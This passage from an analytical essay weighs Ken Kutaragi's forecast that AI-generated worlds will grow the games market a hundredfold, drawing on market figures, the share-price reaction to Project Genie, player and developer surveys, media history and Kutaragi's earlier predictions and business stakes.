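|---|---|---|
| 3 years (by 2029) | 364% | 13% |
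| 10 years | 58% | 9% |
| 20 years | 26% | 6% |
| 30 years | 17% | 4% |

The games market roughly doubled between 2014 and 2024, growing by about 8% a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take 60 years. The market isn't taking off now, either. Haruki Maeda (2026), in *今年のコンソール市場は「買い切りゲームが売れまくり、課金売上はごっそり減少」との予測* ("Console forecast for this year: one-off purchases boom, in-game spending slumps"), reports a forecast that, on consoles, sales of games people buy once would rise 24% in 2026 and spending inside games would fall 15.4%. Much of the rise is probably due to a new *Grand Theft Auto*, which came out in November and is nothing like an AI daydream.

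A company can grow 26% a year for two decades. Google's revenue rose about 110-fold, from $3.2 billion in 2004 to $350 billion in 2024, largely from selling advertising, much of which had previously gone to newspapers, magazines and television. The games market is already nearly 60 times as large as Google's revenue was in 2004, so it would have to take over far more of the economy to grow as much.

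Kutaragi's hundredfold market would have to include spending from outside entertainment. The accountancy firm PwC put global entertainment and media revenue at $2.9 trillion in 2024, including advertising and internet access as well as games, films, television, music and books. If AI daydreams absorbed all of it, they would still need another $16 trillion. The world spends very roughly $5 trillion a year on education, $6 trillion on information technology and $7 trillion on travel. These categories overlap, but even if they didn't, daydreams would have to take nearly all of that money. A generated world might replace some lessons and the occasional holiday, but it can't provide the physical things travellers pay for, such as hotel beds.

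Lower production costs don't make a $19 trillion market any easier to reach. If ten people can do the work of hundreds, and thousands of teams compete, prices are likely to fall. People also have limited time. If everyone on Earth spent two hours a day in generated worlds, they would have to pay about $3 an hour to reach that total. That is in the middle of the hourly cost range for Streaming-AAA's chips, so the market could get that large if generation stayed expensive and people paid anyway. Most of the money would then go to the owners of data centres. If generation became cheap enough for everyone to use, the total would be much harder to reach.

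Kutaragi had been thinking along these lines for at least two years. At the Tokyo Game Show in September 2024, he said the industry could grow by more than 10 to 100 times as it entered an age of real-time computing, according to GamesBeat's *Ken Kutaragi sees gaming leading the way to AI, real-time computing* (2024). Such a wide range suggests an ambition rather than a calculation, and in October 2026 he gave only the higher figure. Tenfold growth is far easier to defend. It would bring the market to about $1.9 trillion, which would take 12% growth a year for 20 years. Games could reach that size by absorbing a large part of film, television and social media, without also taking in spending on schools and hotels.

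His stated reason in 2026 is that AI will turn games into entertainment that can, in Đorđe P's translation, "change human sensibilities". Even if it does, people may not pay much for it, just as they love music but pay very little for it.

### Game shares after Project Genie

Investors could react to a similar idea in January 2026, when Google opened Project Genie, the public version of Genie 3, to subscribers in the United States. *Videogame stocks slide on Google’s AI model* (Kachwala, 2026) reports that by the next afternoon, 30 January, shares in Take-Two, which publishes *Grand Theft Auto*, had fallen 10%, Roblox over 12%, and Unity, which makes a widely used game engine, 21%. Unity had fallen further earlier in the day. Video Games Chronicle's *Numerous video game company share prices dropped following Google’s Project Genie* (2026) put that drop at 35%, but the prices it lists, a previous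 close of $38.40 and a low of $27.80, give about 28%.

Many people in the industry thought this was absurd. PocketGamer.biz's *Google's Project Genie sparks fall in gaming shares* (2026) reported that Andrew Green, the chief executive of Storygrounds, said it showed "how little Wall Street understands games", and that the consultant Eric Kress pointed to Google's record in games. Project Genie could produce only 60 seconds of a world at a time. Piotr Poniatowski, a bank analyst, told Sherwood News that it was a "one-minute-long walking simulator generator" and that players couldn't climb, dodge or shoot.

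Unity's chief executive, Matthew Bromberg, argued that world models give unpredictable results, while a game needs the same action to have the same effect every time. He expects developers to use the models for a first draft and then build the rules in Unity. He had a motive to reassure shareholders, but his description of the technology was accurate, and researchers have since built hybrid systems on a similar principle. Robert Coolbrith, an analyst at Evercore ISI, added that investors were ignoring the value of creativity and of having friends in the same game.

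The shares didn't recover immediately despite these arguments. In mid-February, Sherwood News reported that game companies had lost billions of dollars in value and that investors remained wary, even though the investment bank Raymond James had upgraded Take-Two and called the mood "overdone". By then it was hard to separate Genie's effect from other troubles. Expensive memory was hurting console makers, and shares of companies in other industries were falling whenever someone announced an AI product that might compete with those companies.

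The fall in Take-Two's share price shows that some investors took the threat to existing games seriously, but it doesn't support the prediction of a hundredfold larger market. If industry sales grew a hundredfold, a company that lost nine-tenths of its market share would still sell ten times as much as it does now, so investors who expected that growth would have had little reason to sell Take-Two. Those who sold seem to have expected more competitors making more games at lower cost, which would follow if Kutaragi is right about small teams.

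## Whether players and developers would give up designed games

Kutaragi predicts that imagining will become content, but in the published quotations he doesn't argue that people will like the result better than a designed game, one whose makers set the rules, goals and world before anyone plays. He may not think so himself, given his hopes for small teams making AAA titles. Anyone who takes GamesRadar+'s headline literally needs an argument like this:

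1. AI will generate worlds that respond to the user, at the quality of a console game.
2. People will prefer worlds made from their own imagination to worlds that somebody else designed.
3. That preference will draw time and money away from designed games.
4. So AI daydreams will displace designed games.

Even if the technology arrives on time, making the first premise true, the argument still needs players to prefer AI daydreams strongly enough to give up designed games. Someone who plays *Mario Kart* with the family all evening and then spends twenty minutes in a generated fantasy before bed likes both, and designed games lose nothing. Evidence that designed games would lose some players also isn't evidence that they would disappear.

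### The appeal of a world of one's own

An AI generator could make a game about a player's own street, or give a dead character the ending that one fan wanted. A studio can't do either, because it has to sell the same game to hundreds of thousands of people.

Tastes differ enough to make this attractive. The consultancy Bain & Company asked 5,339 gamers in June 2026 what kind of experience they wanted most, and no answer got more than 26% (*Gaming Report 2026*, 2026). Two-thirds wanted a sequel, a game much like their favourites, or no new game at all. A generator could still serve players who want something familiar by producing another chapter of a favourite game the same evening, if the owner of the characters allowed it.

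Many people already spend time with software that responds only to them. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Among American adults who use the internet, 27% make significant emotional or social use of AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026). Character.AI, where people chat and act out scenes with invented characters, had about 20 million monthly users in 2025.

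So people do want personal attention from a machine. It is less clear that they want whole worlds from one, because a companion is a single character and many users want company rather than fiction. Young people in most of the countries were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland. Gallup's researchers couldn't tell whether AI companions add to human relationships or replace them, and Gault doesn't report any comparison with games.

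Player-made content is another comparison. In a 2024 survey, about 80% of gamers had played a game with levels, modes or items made by other players (Bain & Company, 2025). BCG (2025) surveyed about 3,000 gamers and found that over 40% were using more player-made content than the year before, but only 10% to 15% had made any themselves.

A good *Roblox* game can take months and some programming. AI could remove that barrier, but easier tools may not lead most players to make their own games. Writing a story takes only a pencil, and most people still read far more stories than they write. People also pay for films and games, although they have always been able to daydream for free. A generated daydream would be more vivid than a private one, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that people want things from other people's imaginations that they can't get from their own.

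### What other people add

One of those things is a fixed challenge, such as a boss whose sword always takes the same time to fall. A generated world can offer this if an engine stores the rules, but somebody still has to decide how hard the boss should be. A user who can change the difficulty will be tempted to lower it after repeated defeats. If the AI sets the difficulty beforehand and won't change it, the user is playing a game designed by the AI. Studios might lose business to AI designers, but designed games would survive.

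Competition also requires fairness. Two players can't have a meaningful race if one of them can imagine a shortcut. Generated content can still support a fair contest. The 2013 PC version of *Spelunky*, a game about exploring caves, generates a new set of levels every day and gives every player one attempt at it. An AI could do this with far richer worlds, but it couldn't let each competitor's imagination shape the course during the race. AI-run contests would therefore become less like daydreams as they became fairer.

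People also like to talk about what they have played, and a private fantasy gives friends little to discuss. However, users could publish their worlds and invite people in, as they already do in *Roblox* and *Minecraft*.

That is a good reply, but it weakens the case for personal content. If thousands of people visit one person's world, nearly all of them are enjoying someone else's imagination. Bain & Company found that the huge growth in the number of games has concentrated players, especially younger ones, on a much narrower set of games. In BCG's survey, 55% of gamers said they would try a new game if their favourite creator switched to it. Even with millions of generated worlds available, most people could easily gather in a few.

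The objection about surprise is harder to judge. Kazuma Kaneko, the artist best known for the *Megami Tensei* role-playing games, argues that creators have to control an audience's emotions through surprise, edginess and what he calls "poison". He thinks AI can't do this because it lacks people's selfish, "impure" desires, according to Automaton's *Megami Tensei artist Kazuma Kaneko thinks AI replacing parts of game dev* (2026).

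Kaneko's argument goes too far. Software could find out by trial what moves an audience, as the producers of the Chinese AI dramas already do, and it wouldn't need desires of its own. A user could also ask for a world that is sometimes cruel. But Kaneko has a point about products that learn from approval. A system that learns mainly from whether users are pleased may avoid killing a character they love because they would hate it at the time, even though they would remember the death for years.

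Hideo Kojima, who created *Metal Gear* and *Death Stranding*, described a different kind of surprise in an interview with もぐ水 (2026), *「作っている過程が本当のものづくり」* ("Real creation is in the process of making"). He wants players to come across musicians, writers and fashion in his games, look them up afterwards and widen their interests. A world built from what the user already imagines is badly suited to this. An AI system could introduce a musician, and has far more to choose from than Kojima does, but it would then be acting as an author, and the user would have to want one.

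There is some precedent for Julian Togelius's warning that more generated content might be more boring. *No Man's Sky* launched in 2016 with about 18 quintillion algorithmically generated planets, and many players complained that the planets soon felt alike. Its studio spent the following years adding missions, vehicles and ways to play together, and the game's reputation recovered. Yet *Minecraft* also generates its landscapes, and it has sold more than 300 million copies. This is probably because *Minecraft* players use the landscape to build and survive under firm rules, whereas the planets in early *No Man's Sky* were meant to be interesting in themselves.

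The best reply to Togelius is that modern AI can produce much more variety than the algorithms in either game, but this doesn't fully answer him because variety without consequences can also be dull. According to NYU Tandon, he suggests that developers use the "psychedelic quality" of generative systems rather than assume that players want unlimited freedom. That could lead to odd and memorable new games, which people would still have to design.

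Kojima's objection to AI in his own work applies to users as well. "Getting a finished picture is not what's fun about drawing; it's the process," he says in GamesRadar+'s *Metal Gear creator Hideo Kojima says he'll be dead by then*, and he compares this to building with Lego or model kits. A *Minecraft* player who spends months building a cathedral would lose the activity they enjoyed if a prompt produced it for them. Some people will find the same pleasure in revising prompts, though Kojima says he doesn't.

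These objections show that the most convincing improvements to generated worlds, such as fixed rules and shared worlds, make them more like designed games. They don't show that generated worlds will fail, and people may well come to love worlds with these improvements. But that would support a claim about AI as a designer, while the second premise is about each person's own imagination.

### Players who dislike AI in games

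Surveys conflict on how players feel about generative AI. The research company Quantic Foundry (2025) found intense hostility to it among gamers, and GDC (2026), which runs a large annual conference for game developers, found similar attitudes in the industry. However, GamesBeat's *Boston Consulting Group Video Gaming Report 2026* presents players as largely comfortable with it.

| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
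|---|---|---|---|
| Quantic Foundry, October to December 2025 | 1,799 gamers who volunteered | Attitude to generative AI in video games | 85% negative; 63% chose the most negative answer |
| BCG, late 2025, as reported by GamesBeat | About 3,000 gamers | Concern about AI-generated art, storylines or dialogue | Under 10% concerned, even among older gamers |
| Bain & Company, June 2026 | 5,339 gamers worldwide | Comfort with the industry's use of AI, compared with a year earlier | 42% more comfortable; 44% unchanged; under one in seven less |
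| GDC, 2026 | Over 2,300 games professionals | Effect of generative AI on the industry | 52% negative; 7% positive |

The results for players differ too much to all describe the same public. Quantic Foundry surveyed people who had just taken its free test of gamer motivation and agreed to answer more questions. They are probably keener on games than average and more likely to have strong opinions about how studios make them. BCG and Bain seem to have reached a broader range of players, but both firms advise companies on adopting AI, and a question about "concern" can miss people who dislike something without worrying about it. Bain's question also measures change, so a player who went from loathing AI to disliking it would count as more comfortable.

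The surveys differ most on teenagers. In Bain & Company's survey, 59% of those aged 13 to 17 had become more comfortable with AI in games over the year. In Quantic Foundry's, only 3% of that age group had a positive attitude, compared with 22% of players aged 45 and over. Differences in wording can't easily explain this gap, so the two firms most likely reached very different teenagers. Among Quantic Foundry's respondents overall, the share who were negative about AI-generated quests and dialogue rose from 46% in 2024 to 77% for quests and 83% for dialogue by late 2025.

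Survey answers may not predict what people play. The shooting game *Arc Raiders* became a surprise hit even though its developer used AI to generate some of the voices from recordings of actors. The developer still described the backlash against AI in games as "sensational", according to Bloomberg's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026).

More importantly, all these questions concern AI in ordinary games. A player who objects to an AI-generated voice may think that an actor should have had the work, or that a full-price game should contain human performances. Neither complaint applies in the same way to a private castle that no studio would have made, although the complaint that AI companies trained their models on artists' work without permission applies to both. A player may also accept a studio's use of AI to find bugs but have no wish to generate a world.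 Even Quantic Foundry's respondents were less hostile to AI that adjusts a game's difficulty, with 26% positive and 24% neutral.

Quantic Foundry found that the players who care most about stories and customisation, who might seem the natural audience for AI daydreams, were slightly more negative about AI than others. Each interest had a correlation of −0.12 with attitudes to AI, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. A correlation of that size accounts for less than 2% of the variation in attitudes, so plenty of story lovers could still enjoy generated worlds.

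Bain & Company asked players which experiences they preferred, which is the closest thing to a direct measure of whether they would give up designed games. A third of players aged 13 to 17 wanted open sandboxes or player-made worlds, compared with 15% or fewer of those aged 50 and over. The audience for generated worlds will grow if today's teenagers keep that taste, but they may lose it as they get older. A sandbox built by other people is also quite different from a private fantasy.

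### What developers want

Developers have become much more hostile to generative AI. According to GDC, the share who consider it bad for the industry rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Artists were the most negative, at 64%, followed by designers and writers at 63%. Only 7% of all respondents thought the effect was positive, compared with 19% of executives.

Concern about jobs explains at least part of developers' negative view of generative AI. More than a quarter of the respondents had been laid off in the previous two years. Over a third still use generative AI at work, mostly for research, brainstorming and routine tasks. The survey is good evidence that developers don't welcome AI's effect on their profession, but it doesn't show whether they would make generated worlds if players started paying for them.

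Kojima's view of AI is more mixed than the headlines about him suggest. In June, shortly after appearing in an AI-generated advertisement for an exhibition, he said he wasn't interested in AI and didn't expect to live to see it create art (Gach, 2026, *Hideo Kojima Says He’s Not Interested In AI*). He has also called AI a "friend" that can take over tedious work. In *Hideo Kojima says AI lacks what makes the creative process fun* (Đorđe P, 2026), he praises it for helping teams meet deadlines faster but worries about losing the enjoyment of making things.

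Kojima expects things to be fine for another five to ten years, but fears that AI could later play a key role in creative work if nobody restricts it. That danger would come in the 2030s, after Kutaragi's date. Kojima told もぐ水 that games, films, comics, music and fashion are becoming one in the digital world, and Kutaragi agrees. But Kojima wants creators to bring them together, while Kutaragi is happy for users and AI to do it.

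Masahiro Sakurai's position is the most practical. He doesn't use generative AI, even to bounce ideas off, and he didn't use it for *Kirby Air Riders*. He told an audience in November that people don't yet trust AI graphics, and that for now his team gets better results by thinking for itself. But some games sell millions of copies and still lose money, and he suspects developers who refuse ever to use AI may fall further behind, according to Famitsu. His reluctance could therefore weaken as costs rise or the tools improve. Nothing in his remarks suggests he would hand the design of a game to its players.

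Kaneko has gone further than either of them in practice. His card game *Tsukuyomi* has 3,600 cards made by an AI model trained on his art, and some fans boycotted the game. He thinks AI will inevitably replace some jobs, and compares it to the sewing machine, which put seamstresses out of work while their skills survived in high fashion. If he is right, designed games might become fewer and more distinctive, with AI supplying the everyday product. Of the three, Kaneko comes closest to Kutaragi's forecast, but he still thinks the best work will need a human author.

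Hideaki Nishino runs Sony Interactive Entertainment, the company behind PlayStation, so his view bears most directly on what Kutaragi's old business will do. He promises "gaming experiences like never before" and expects AI to bring more creators and a greater variety of games. Sony's studios already use a tool called Mockingbird to animate faces from actors' performances in a fraction of a second, which used to take hours. But Nishino says the vision and design of Sony's games will always come from its studios, and PC Gamer's *Sony Interactive Entertainment chief says AI will enable 'gaming experiences'* quotes him as saying that AI is there to augment creators, "not to replace them". Sony has an interest in saying this because it owns a large catalogue of characters, but its plan is still to make more designed games, and to make them faster.

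Kutaragi's view is more common among the heads of technology firms, though neither Elon Musk nor Meta's Mark Zuckerberg quite predicts the end of designed games. Musk has promised to "release a great AI-generated game" before the end of 2026, which players could enjoy without imagining anything. Zuckerberg told investors in January to imagine people creating a world or a game from a prompt and sharing it with those they care about, which depends on other people wanting to visit.

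### Cinemas after television, consoles after phones

Even if many people came to prefer generated worlds, designed games would lose out only if people spent time and money on those worlds that they would otherwise have spent on designed games. Earlier media give some idea of how a new form of entertainment draws time and money from older ones.

Television badly damaged cinemas. In Britain, people went to the cinema 1,635 million times in 1946, or about 33 times each. As the number of television licences rose from 4.5 million in 1955 to about 10.5 million in 1960, annual admissions fell from 1,182 million to 501 million. They reached a low of 54 million in 1984, roughly one visit per person and 97% below the 1946 peak. Better cinemas helped admissions recover to about 177 million in 2018.

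Television wasn't the only cause of the decline in cinema admissions. They had already fallen by about 15% between 1946 and 1950, when very few homes had a set, and home video contributed to the losses of the early 1980s. But television's success shows that a new medium doesn't need higher quality to draw audiences from an older one. Television had a small, grey picture, but it was cheaper and more convenient than the cinema. Generated worlds could draw players from designed games in the same way if they became cheap.

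Films survived because people watched them on television and later on video. Audiences gave up trips to the cinema but kept watching stories made by professionals. For games, the equivalent would be losing consoles or game shops, not designed games. Television is therefore a good precedent for the damage a convenient rival can do, but it gives little reason to think people would prefer their own creations.

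Mobile games seem to have mostly brought new money into the industry rather than taking it from consoles. Apple opened its App Store in 2008, and by 2025 players were spending nearly $130 billion a year inside mobile games, almost half of the industry's revenue, according to BCG. BCG's *Video Gaming Report 2026* notes that the industry doubled in size during the 2010s. Home consoles also held up well, with Sony selling over 87 million PlayStation 3s and then over 117 million PlayStation 4s.

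Sales of handheld consoles fell, however. Nintendo sold 154 million DS handhelds, released in 2004, but only about 76 million of the successor, the 3DS, which came out when many people already had cheap games on their phones. Nintendo recovered with the Switch, which works both as a handheld and on a television and has sold more than 150 million units. Many things affect a console's sales, but it makes sense that phones hurt the product they most resembled while bringing in people who had never owned a console.

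On that pattern, generated worlds would first threaten the products most like them, likely role-play chatbots and relaxed sandbox and life-simulation games in which nobody keeps score. Ranked matches and difficult adventures would be safer. Much of the time people spent in generated worlds might come from activities other than games. Gault reported that in the Gallup survey, 72% of young people said they spent time online scrolling through short videos and posts, and six in ten often or always scrolled when they were lonely. A fantasy that starts immediately and requires no skill would compete directly with that habit.

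However, games may have less room to grow than they did when smartphones arrived. Bain & Company found that gaming's share of all media use has stopped rising, and concluded that "the hours are largely spoken for". By its figures, revenue is growing by only about 3% a year. BCG is more hopeful, forecasting 6% annual growth from 2026 to 2030, and 55% of the gamers it surveyed said they had played more over the past six months. If Bain is right, a popular new medium would be more likely to take hours from existing games than phones were in 2008.

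Designed games could lose much of their income if a small group of players left. The 20% of gamers who spend the most account for about three-quarters of all spending in Bain & Company's survey. If a quarter of them switched entirely to generated worlds, designed games would lose about 19% of their income, compared with about 6% if a quarter of all other gamers switched. People who make game content for public use are twice as likely as others to spend money, and they are also the most likely to enjoy shaping a world with AI.

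Players who have put years into a game are difficult to lure away. Sony's *Concord*, a $40 team shooter released in 2024, struggled to attract people already invested in free rivals such as *Overwatch*, and Sony took it offline after two weeks. A generated world would face the same problem, because players who leave a favourite game also leave behind their rank, their purchases and the friends they play with.

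Companies whose platforms players are already attached to could add generated worlds. *Roblox* has teenage users, their friends lists and a system for paying creators, and Bain describes it as a centre of gravity for the industry. If its users could describe a world and invite their friends into it, much of the new activity might take place on an existing games platform, and smaller studios would then be at greater risk than *Roblox*.

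## Kutaragi's earlier forecasts and his stake in AI

Kutaragi's prediction gets attention largely because he was right about the PlayStation when most of the people he approached thought it couldn't work. But he had a team to build the PlayStation, whereas real-time AI generation depends mostly on Google, Tencent, Runway and the chip makers, whose work is harder for him to forecast than his own plans were.

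Kutaragi was born in Tokyo in 1950 and joined Sony in 1975. In the 1980s he designed the sound chip for Nintendo's Super Famicom console, at first without telling his superiors. He became president of Sony Computer Entertainment, the PlayStation business, in 1999. Since leaving Sony in 2007 he has taught at several universities, and the Game Developers Conference gave him a lifetime achievement award in 2014 (Barnhill, *Ken Kutaragi*, 2024).

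Six of his bets and forecasts are specific enough to compare with what happened.

| Date | Bet or forecast | Who had to make it happen | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 to 1994 | A home console can draw 3D graphics in real time | His own team | Clearly right |
| 1999 | PlayStation 2 games will be like films, with characters that seem to think | His team and game makers | Mixed |
| 1999 | "Computer entertainment" will outgrow the games market | The industry and the public | Right about growth, wrong about the name |
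| 2005 | The Cell processor will transform programming and home electronics | Sony, its partners and programmers everywhere | Clearly wrong about Cell |
| 2006 | Networks will be able to stream all game data in perhaps ten years | Sony and network companies | Roughly right about the technology |
| 2022 | The metaverse is pointless and headsets are annoying | Other companies | Looks right so far, but he set no test |

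These are well-documented cases, not a random sample, so they don't give him a success rate.

### Machines he could build

Kutaragi traces the PlayStation to a graphics conference in 1986, where he saw Pixar's short film *Luxo Jr.* Each frame had taken tens of minutes to compute, he said in a talk that Ritsumeikan University published in 2018, and he wanted to see such pictures move in real time. Workstations that could later do this still took a few tenths of a second to respond. One Japanese company used them to show people a new kitchen through a headset, and the lag made them feel sick. A home version seemed so absurd that he didn't mention the idea even inside Sony.

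When he did start asking, nearly every game maker told him that 3D games were impossible. Namco's arcade staff thought so too until they saw a demonstration, then asked to start work that same day. Sega turned him away and said it could make such a machine itself. Trip Hawkins, whose company 3DO was developing a rival console, showed him what turned out to be recorded video and told him that of course it couldn't run in real time. Kutaragi said most Sony executives were "fiercely opposed" too (Cena, 2024, *PlayStation creator Ken Kutaragi says Sony execs opposed device*). The first PlayStation sold more than 100 million units.

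These stories are Kutaragi's own, and he told most of them decades later. At least he was already describing the resistance inside Sony by 2000. PSX2Central's *Newsweek PS2 coverage* (2000) excerpts an interview in which he told Newsweek that the company had found the idea "embarrassing".

Kutaragi had better reasons for confidence than the doubters' reaction suggests. Sega and Namco already had 3D arcade machines costing one or two million yen, using technology that American military contractors had passed to them as the Cold War ended. He concluded that a home version was a matter of time. His 2026 claim about speed follows the same reasoning, since data-centre systems already generate playable video and he expects their price and performance to improve. This similarity is the best reason to count the PlayStation as evidence for the claim. But he had more control in the early 1990s, when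 he could choose the chips and decide what to sacrifice to keep the console cheap.

He was more ambitious about the PlayStation 2. *Sony Smackage* (Sheff, 1999) quotes him promising "content that is like a movie but is really a game", with objects that behave as they do in the real world "or any other version of reality you choose". Sony called the idea "emotion synthesis". According to Game Developer, the console would simulate how characters "think, act, and behave". The Christian Science Monitor compared its graphics with *Toy Story*.

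Sheff also watched Phil Harrison of Sony try to demonstrate trees that grew by rules, with no artist drawing them. When nothing happened, Harrison called out, "I want a tree!" and an engineer had to fetch three colleagues to make the forest grow.

PlayStation 2 games did become more like films, with better physics and longer dramatic scenes. But their characters mostly followed scripts, and no game on the console looked like *Toy Story*, whose frames had each taken hours to render. The PlayStation 2 still sold 160 million units, which shows that people wanted it but doesn't show that the forecast was right. Obsolete Sony points out in *The Disc That Launched the PS2 in Japan* that the ten games available in Japan on the first day included two shogi games and one mahjong game. The console cost about as much as some of the cheaper DVD players, and the Sony executive Shuhei Yoshida remembered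 the DVD of *The Matrix* as its best-selling software at launch.

In July 2000, Sony (2000) announced a larger machine for studios, the GScube, which would draw 1920 × 1080 pixels at 60 frames a second and lead towards "real-time generated e-cinema productions". Sony made very few of them and dropped the project. Film-makers did eventually use live game graphics as scenery, most famously for *The Mandalorian* in 2019, but they used Epic's Unreal Engine.

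Kutaragi made his boldest claims about Cell, the main processor of the PlayStation 3. According to Maragos, Kutaragi said in 2005 that it would "completely change the concept of programming" and was sure of a technology revolution throughout consumer electronics. Cell had one general-purpose core and eight simpler ones, each with a small memory of its own. Programmers had to divide a game's work among the cores and write code to move data in and out of those memories. This changed how PlayStation 3 developers programmed, and many of them hated it.

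Cell had some success outside games. IBM used a version of it in Roadrunner, which in 2008 became the first supercomputer to pass a quadrillion calculations a second, and Toshiba put Cell in an expensive television. But the revolution in home electronics never came, and Sony itself switched to PC-style chips for the PlayStation 4 in 2013.

The idea behind Cell is defensible, because chips with many small processors working in parallel did transform computing, and today's AI runs on them. But the chips that succeeded were graphics processors, mainly Nvidia's, which were easier to program and already in millions of PCs. Kutaragi foresaw the direction of computing but misjudged whose chip would lead it, even though he was in charge of Cell. His dates were also unreliable. The Register (1999) reported that one of his slides implied a PlayStation 3 in about 2002, although another slide gave a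 different date. The console came out in 2006.

### Forecasts that needed other people

Kutaragi's 2006 streaming forecast is the closest precedent for his AI prediction, because it had a date and concerned a new way of delivering games. At the Tokyo Game Show that September, he said consoles still needed discs because networks and servers were too slow to stream all game data in real time. "Perhaps in 10 years it will have materialized," he added (Carless, 2006, *Special*).

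Sony launched a streaming service, PlayStation Now, in 2014, two years before the date he had predicted. It worked well enough to sell, though with more delay than a console at home. But in 2016 most players were still buying discs or downloading whole games. *The Future of Gaming is Higher Prices and Fewer Discs* (Barbour, 2026) still describes PlayStation's move away from physical media as a current development. If AI follows the same course, most people could still be playing designed games in 2039 even if Kutaragi is right about 2029.

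He also said in the 2006 speech that a breakthrough was "almost upon us" in getting processing power over the network. The idea behind his remark this October, that platforms would dissolve into the net, is thus at least twenty years old. Sony's Hideaki Nishino still considers consoles necessary, as Outlook Respawn's *PlayStation CEO Hideaki Nishino Says Consoles are Still Necessary* (2026) reported in June.

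Kutaragi has tried to stop using the word "game" before. In slides for a chip design conference, Sony Computer Entertainment (1999) set out a toy market, a game market and a computer entertainment market, with more dollar signs at each stage. In 2005, Kutaragi told reporters, "We haven't been creating our [past] PlayStations for the sake of games" (quoted by Wollenschlaeger, in *Kutaragi*). A year later, he insisted that the PlayStation 3 was a computer, according to Carless (2006, in *Kutaragi*).

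The market grew enormously, as he expected, but people went on calling the products games. Sony dropped "Computer Entertainment" from the division's name in 2016. This counts against his claim that a much larger market would get a new name, because his earlier forecast was nearly the same and he had the world's most popular console to promote it.

His remarks on headsets are harder to judge. In the Ritsumeikan talk he said that virtual reality was fun but that people were reluctant to wear the equipment. He was much keener on augmented reality, in which glasses lay computer images over a view of the real world. He wondered whether people would one day see stroking a piece of glass in the street as a habit of one era. He said only that this "might" happen, and people still use touchscreens.

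By January 2022 many technology companies were investing in the metaverse, a term for shared virtual worlds where people would work and socialise. In *PlayStation creator Kutaragi snubs metaverse and VR headsets*, Kutaragi told Bloomberg's Mochizuki and Furukawa that he couldn't see the point of the metaverse. He compared polished avatars to anonymous message boards and called headsets "simply annoying", according to Video Games Chronicle's *PlayStation creator Kutaragi ‘can’t see the point’ of the metaverse* (2022).

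That was good judgment at a time of great enthusiasm. Meta's division for headsets and virtual worlds lost more than $47 billion from 2022 to 2024, and Sony cut the price of its PlayStation VR2 from $550 to $400 two years after launch. However, Kutaragi gave an opinion with no date or sales figure that could have proved him wrong, and *Roblox*, which some people count as a metaverse, has done very well.

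In the 2022 interview, Kutaragi also objected that headsets "would isolate you from the real world", but an AI daydream that responds to one person could do the same. He may think a screen in the living room is different, or that "communication" will keep people together, but his published remarks don't make this clear. In 2006 he had himself proposed building games from live map data in an open network for all hardware makers, an idea that reminded Carless of a shared metaverse.

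Cena says Kutaragi also predicted mobile gaming years in advance, but gives no date or quotation, so that claim can't be checked. Kutaragi's 2024 growth forecast has no deadline. Where his forecasts can be checked, he has been better at predicting what computers would be able to do than when people would change their habits. His record therefore gives some support to the claim about real-time generation, but very little to the claims about daydreams, the market and the name.

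### Cyber AI Entertainment and Ascent Robotics

Kutaragi founded Cyber AI Entertainment in October 2009. The "AI" in its name was the Japanese word for love and a pun on the English "eye", not an abbreviation of artificial intelligence, according to GamesBeat's *Sony’s PlayStation visionary launches a new company*. The company started with $223,000 in capital and a vague plan to develop internet services. Kutaragi owned about 90% of it, and Takashi Usuki, another former Sony executive, owned the rest.

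He is still its president. GamesRadar+ says that it "appears to be a consulting company" that helps others build AI technology, which suggests that the public knows little about it. It could profit from AI-generated entertainment if studios paid for its advice, and Kutaragi would receive most of the gain if he has kept his shares. None of the reports mentions a product that generates games or video.

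Ascent Robotics, a Tokyo startup founded by other people, was working on self-driving cars and other applications when Kutaragi took over, according to Synced's *Playstation “Father” Ken Kutaragi Becomes CEO of Tokyo-Based Robotics Startup* (2020). He became chief executive that August and wanted to make affordable robots that could work safely beside people in factories and warehouses, Video Games Chronicle's *PlayStation founder Ken Kutaragi has started a new career in robotics* reported.

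Ascent makes warehouse robots, so it has little to gain directly from AI daydreams. It could gain indirectly, because world models are also useful for training robots and excitement about AI helps AI companies raise money. GamesRadar+ lists Ascent among the companies Kutaragi has led since Sony, but its November article gives his current post only as Cyber AI Entertainment. The reports don't include how many Ascent shares he owns, if any.

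### The charge of a vested interest

Bailey argues in GamesRadar+ that Kutaragi now has a "vested interest in promoting AI" as inevitable. Kutaragi's earlier behaviour gives this some support, since his opinions have often suited his business. In 2020, as Ascent's new chief executive, he said that the world needed "more and more robots in our daily lives", according to ONE Esports' *The inventor of the Sony PlayStation is now paving the path*. Gizmodo's *PlayStation Inventor Thinks the Metaverse Sucks* noted that when he dismissed the metaverse, he was building a company with a different approach to joining the real and virtual worlds.

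Kutaragi's stake in AI is a reason to check his claims, but it isn't evidence that they are false. Anyone can compare his date for real-time generation with the speeds of published systems, and his motives don't affect the result. His stake matters more when he gives no way to check a claim, as with his figure of 3,000 trillion yen for the market. Readers then have only his word to rely on, so it is reasonable to consider his business interests.

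He can also answer that he wanted much the same thing before he ran either company. In 1999 he talked about films that are really games and about versions of reality that people choose. In his 2006 speech he complained that players had become "totally passive" and talked about letting them add to games over the network. So he didn't invent this ambition to promote an AI business. But he had a commercial interest then too, because he was selling consoles and each of these visions required a more powerful PlayStation.

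Some of Kutaragi's remarks go against his interests. At CEREC he called AI a newborn baby, which a consultant who wanted to sell it as finished technology wouldn't do. Sony has put money into Ascent, according to Gamereactor's *The father of PlayStation says VR headsets are simply annoying*, yet he told an interviewer in November that consoles may become unnecessary.

The Ritsumeikan talk is probably the best guide to what he thought of AI before he joined Ascent, although he already had Cyber AI Entertainment. He described a student project in which a program learned to play *Super Mario* better once it had been given something like curiosity. He said that imagining what AI might do with real curiosity sets off a *mōsō*, probably the word translated as "daydreams" in 2026. He then described DeepMind's plan to master the strategy game *StarCraft II* as a step towards simulating the real world.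 He finished by asking what would happen once such systems moved beyond games, which he called a slightly chilling way to end a talk.
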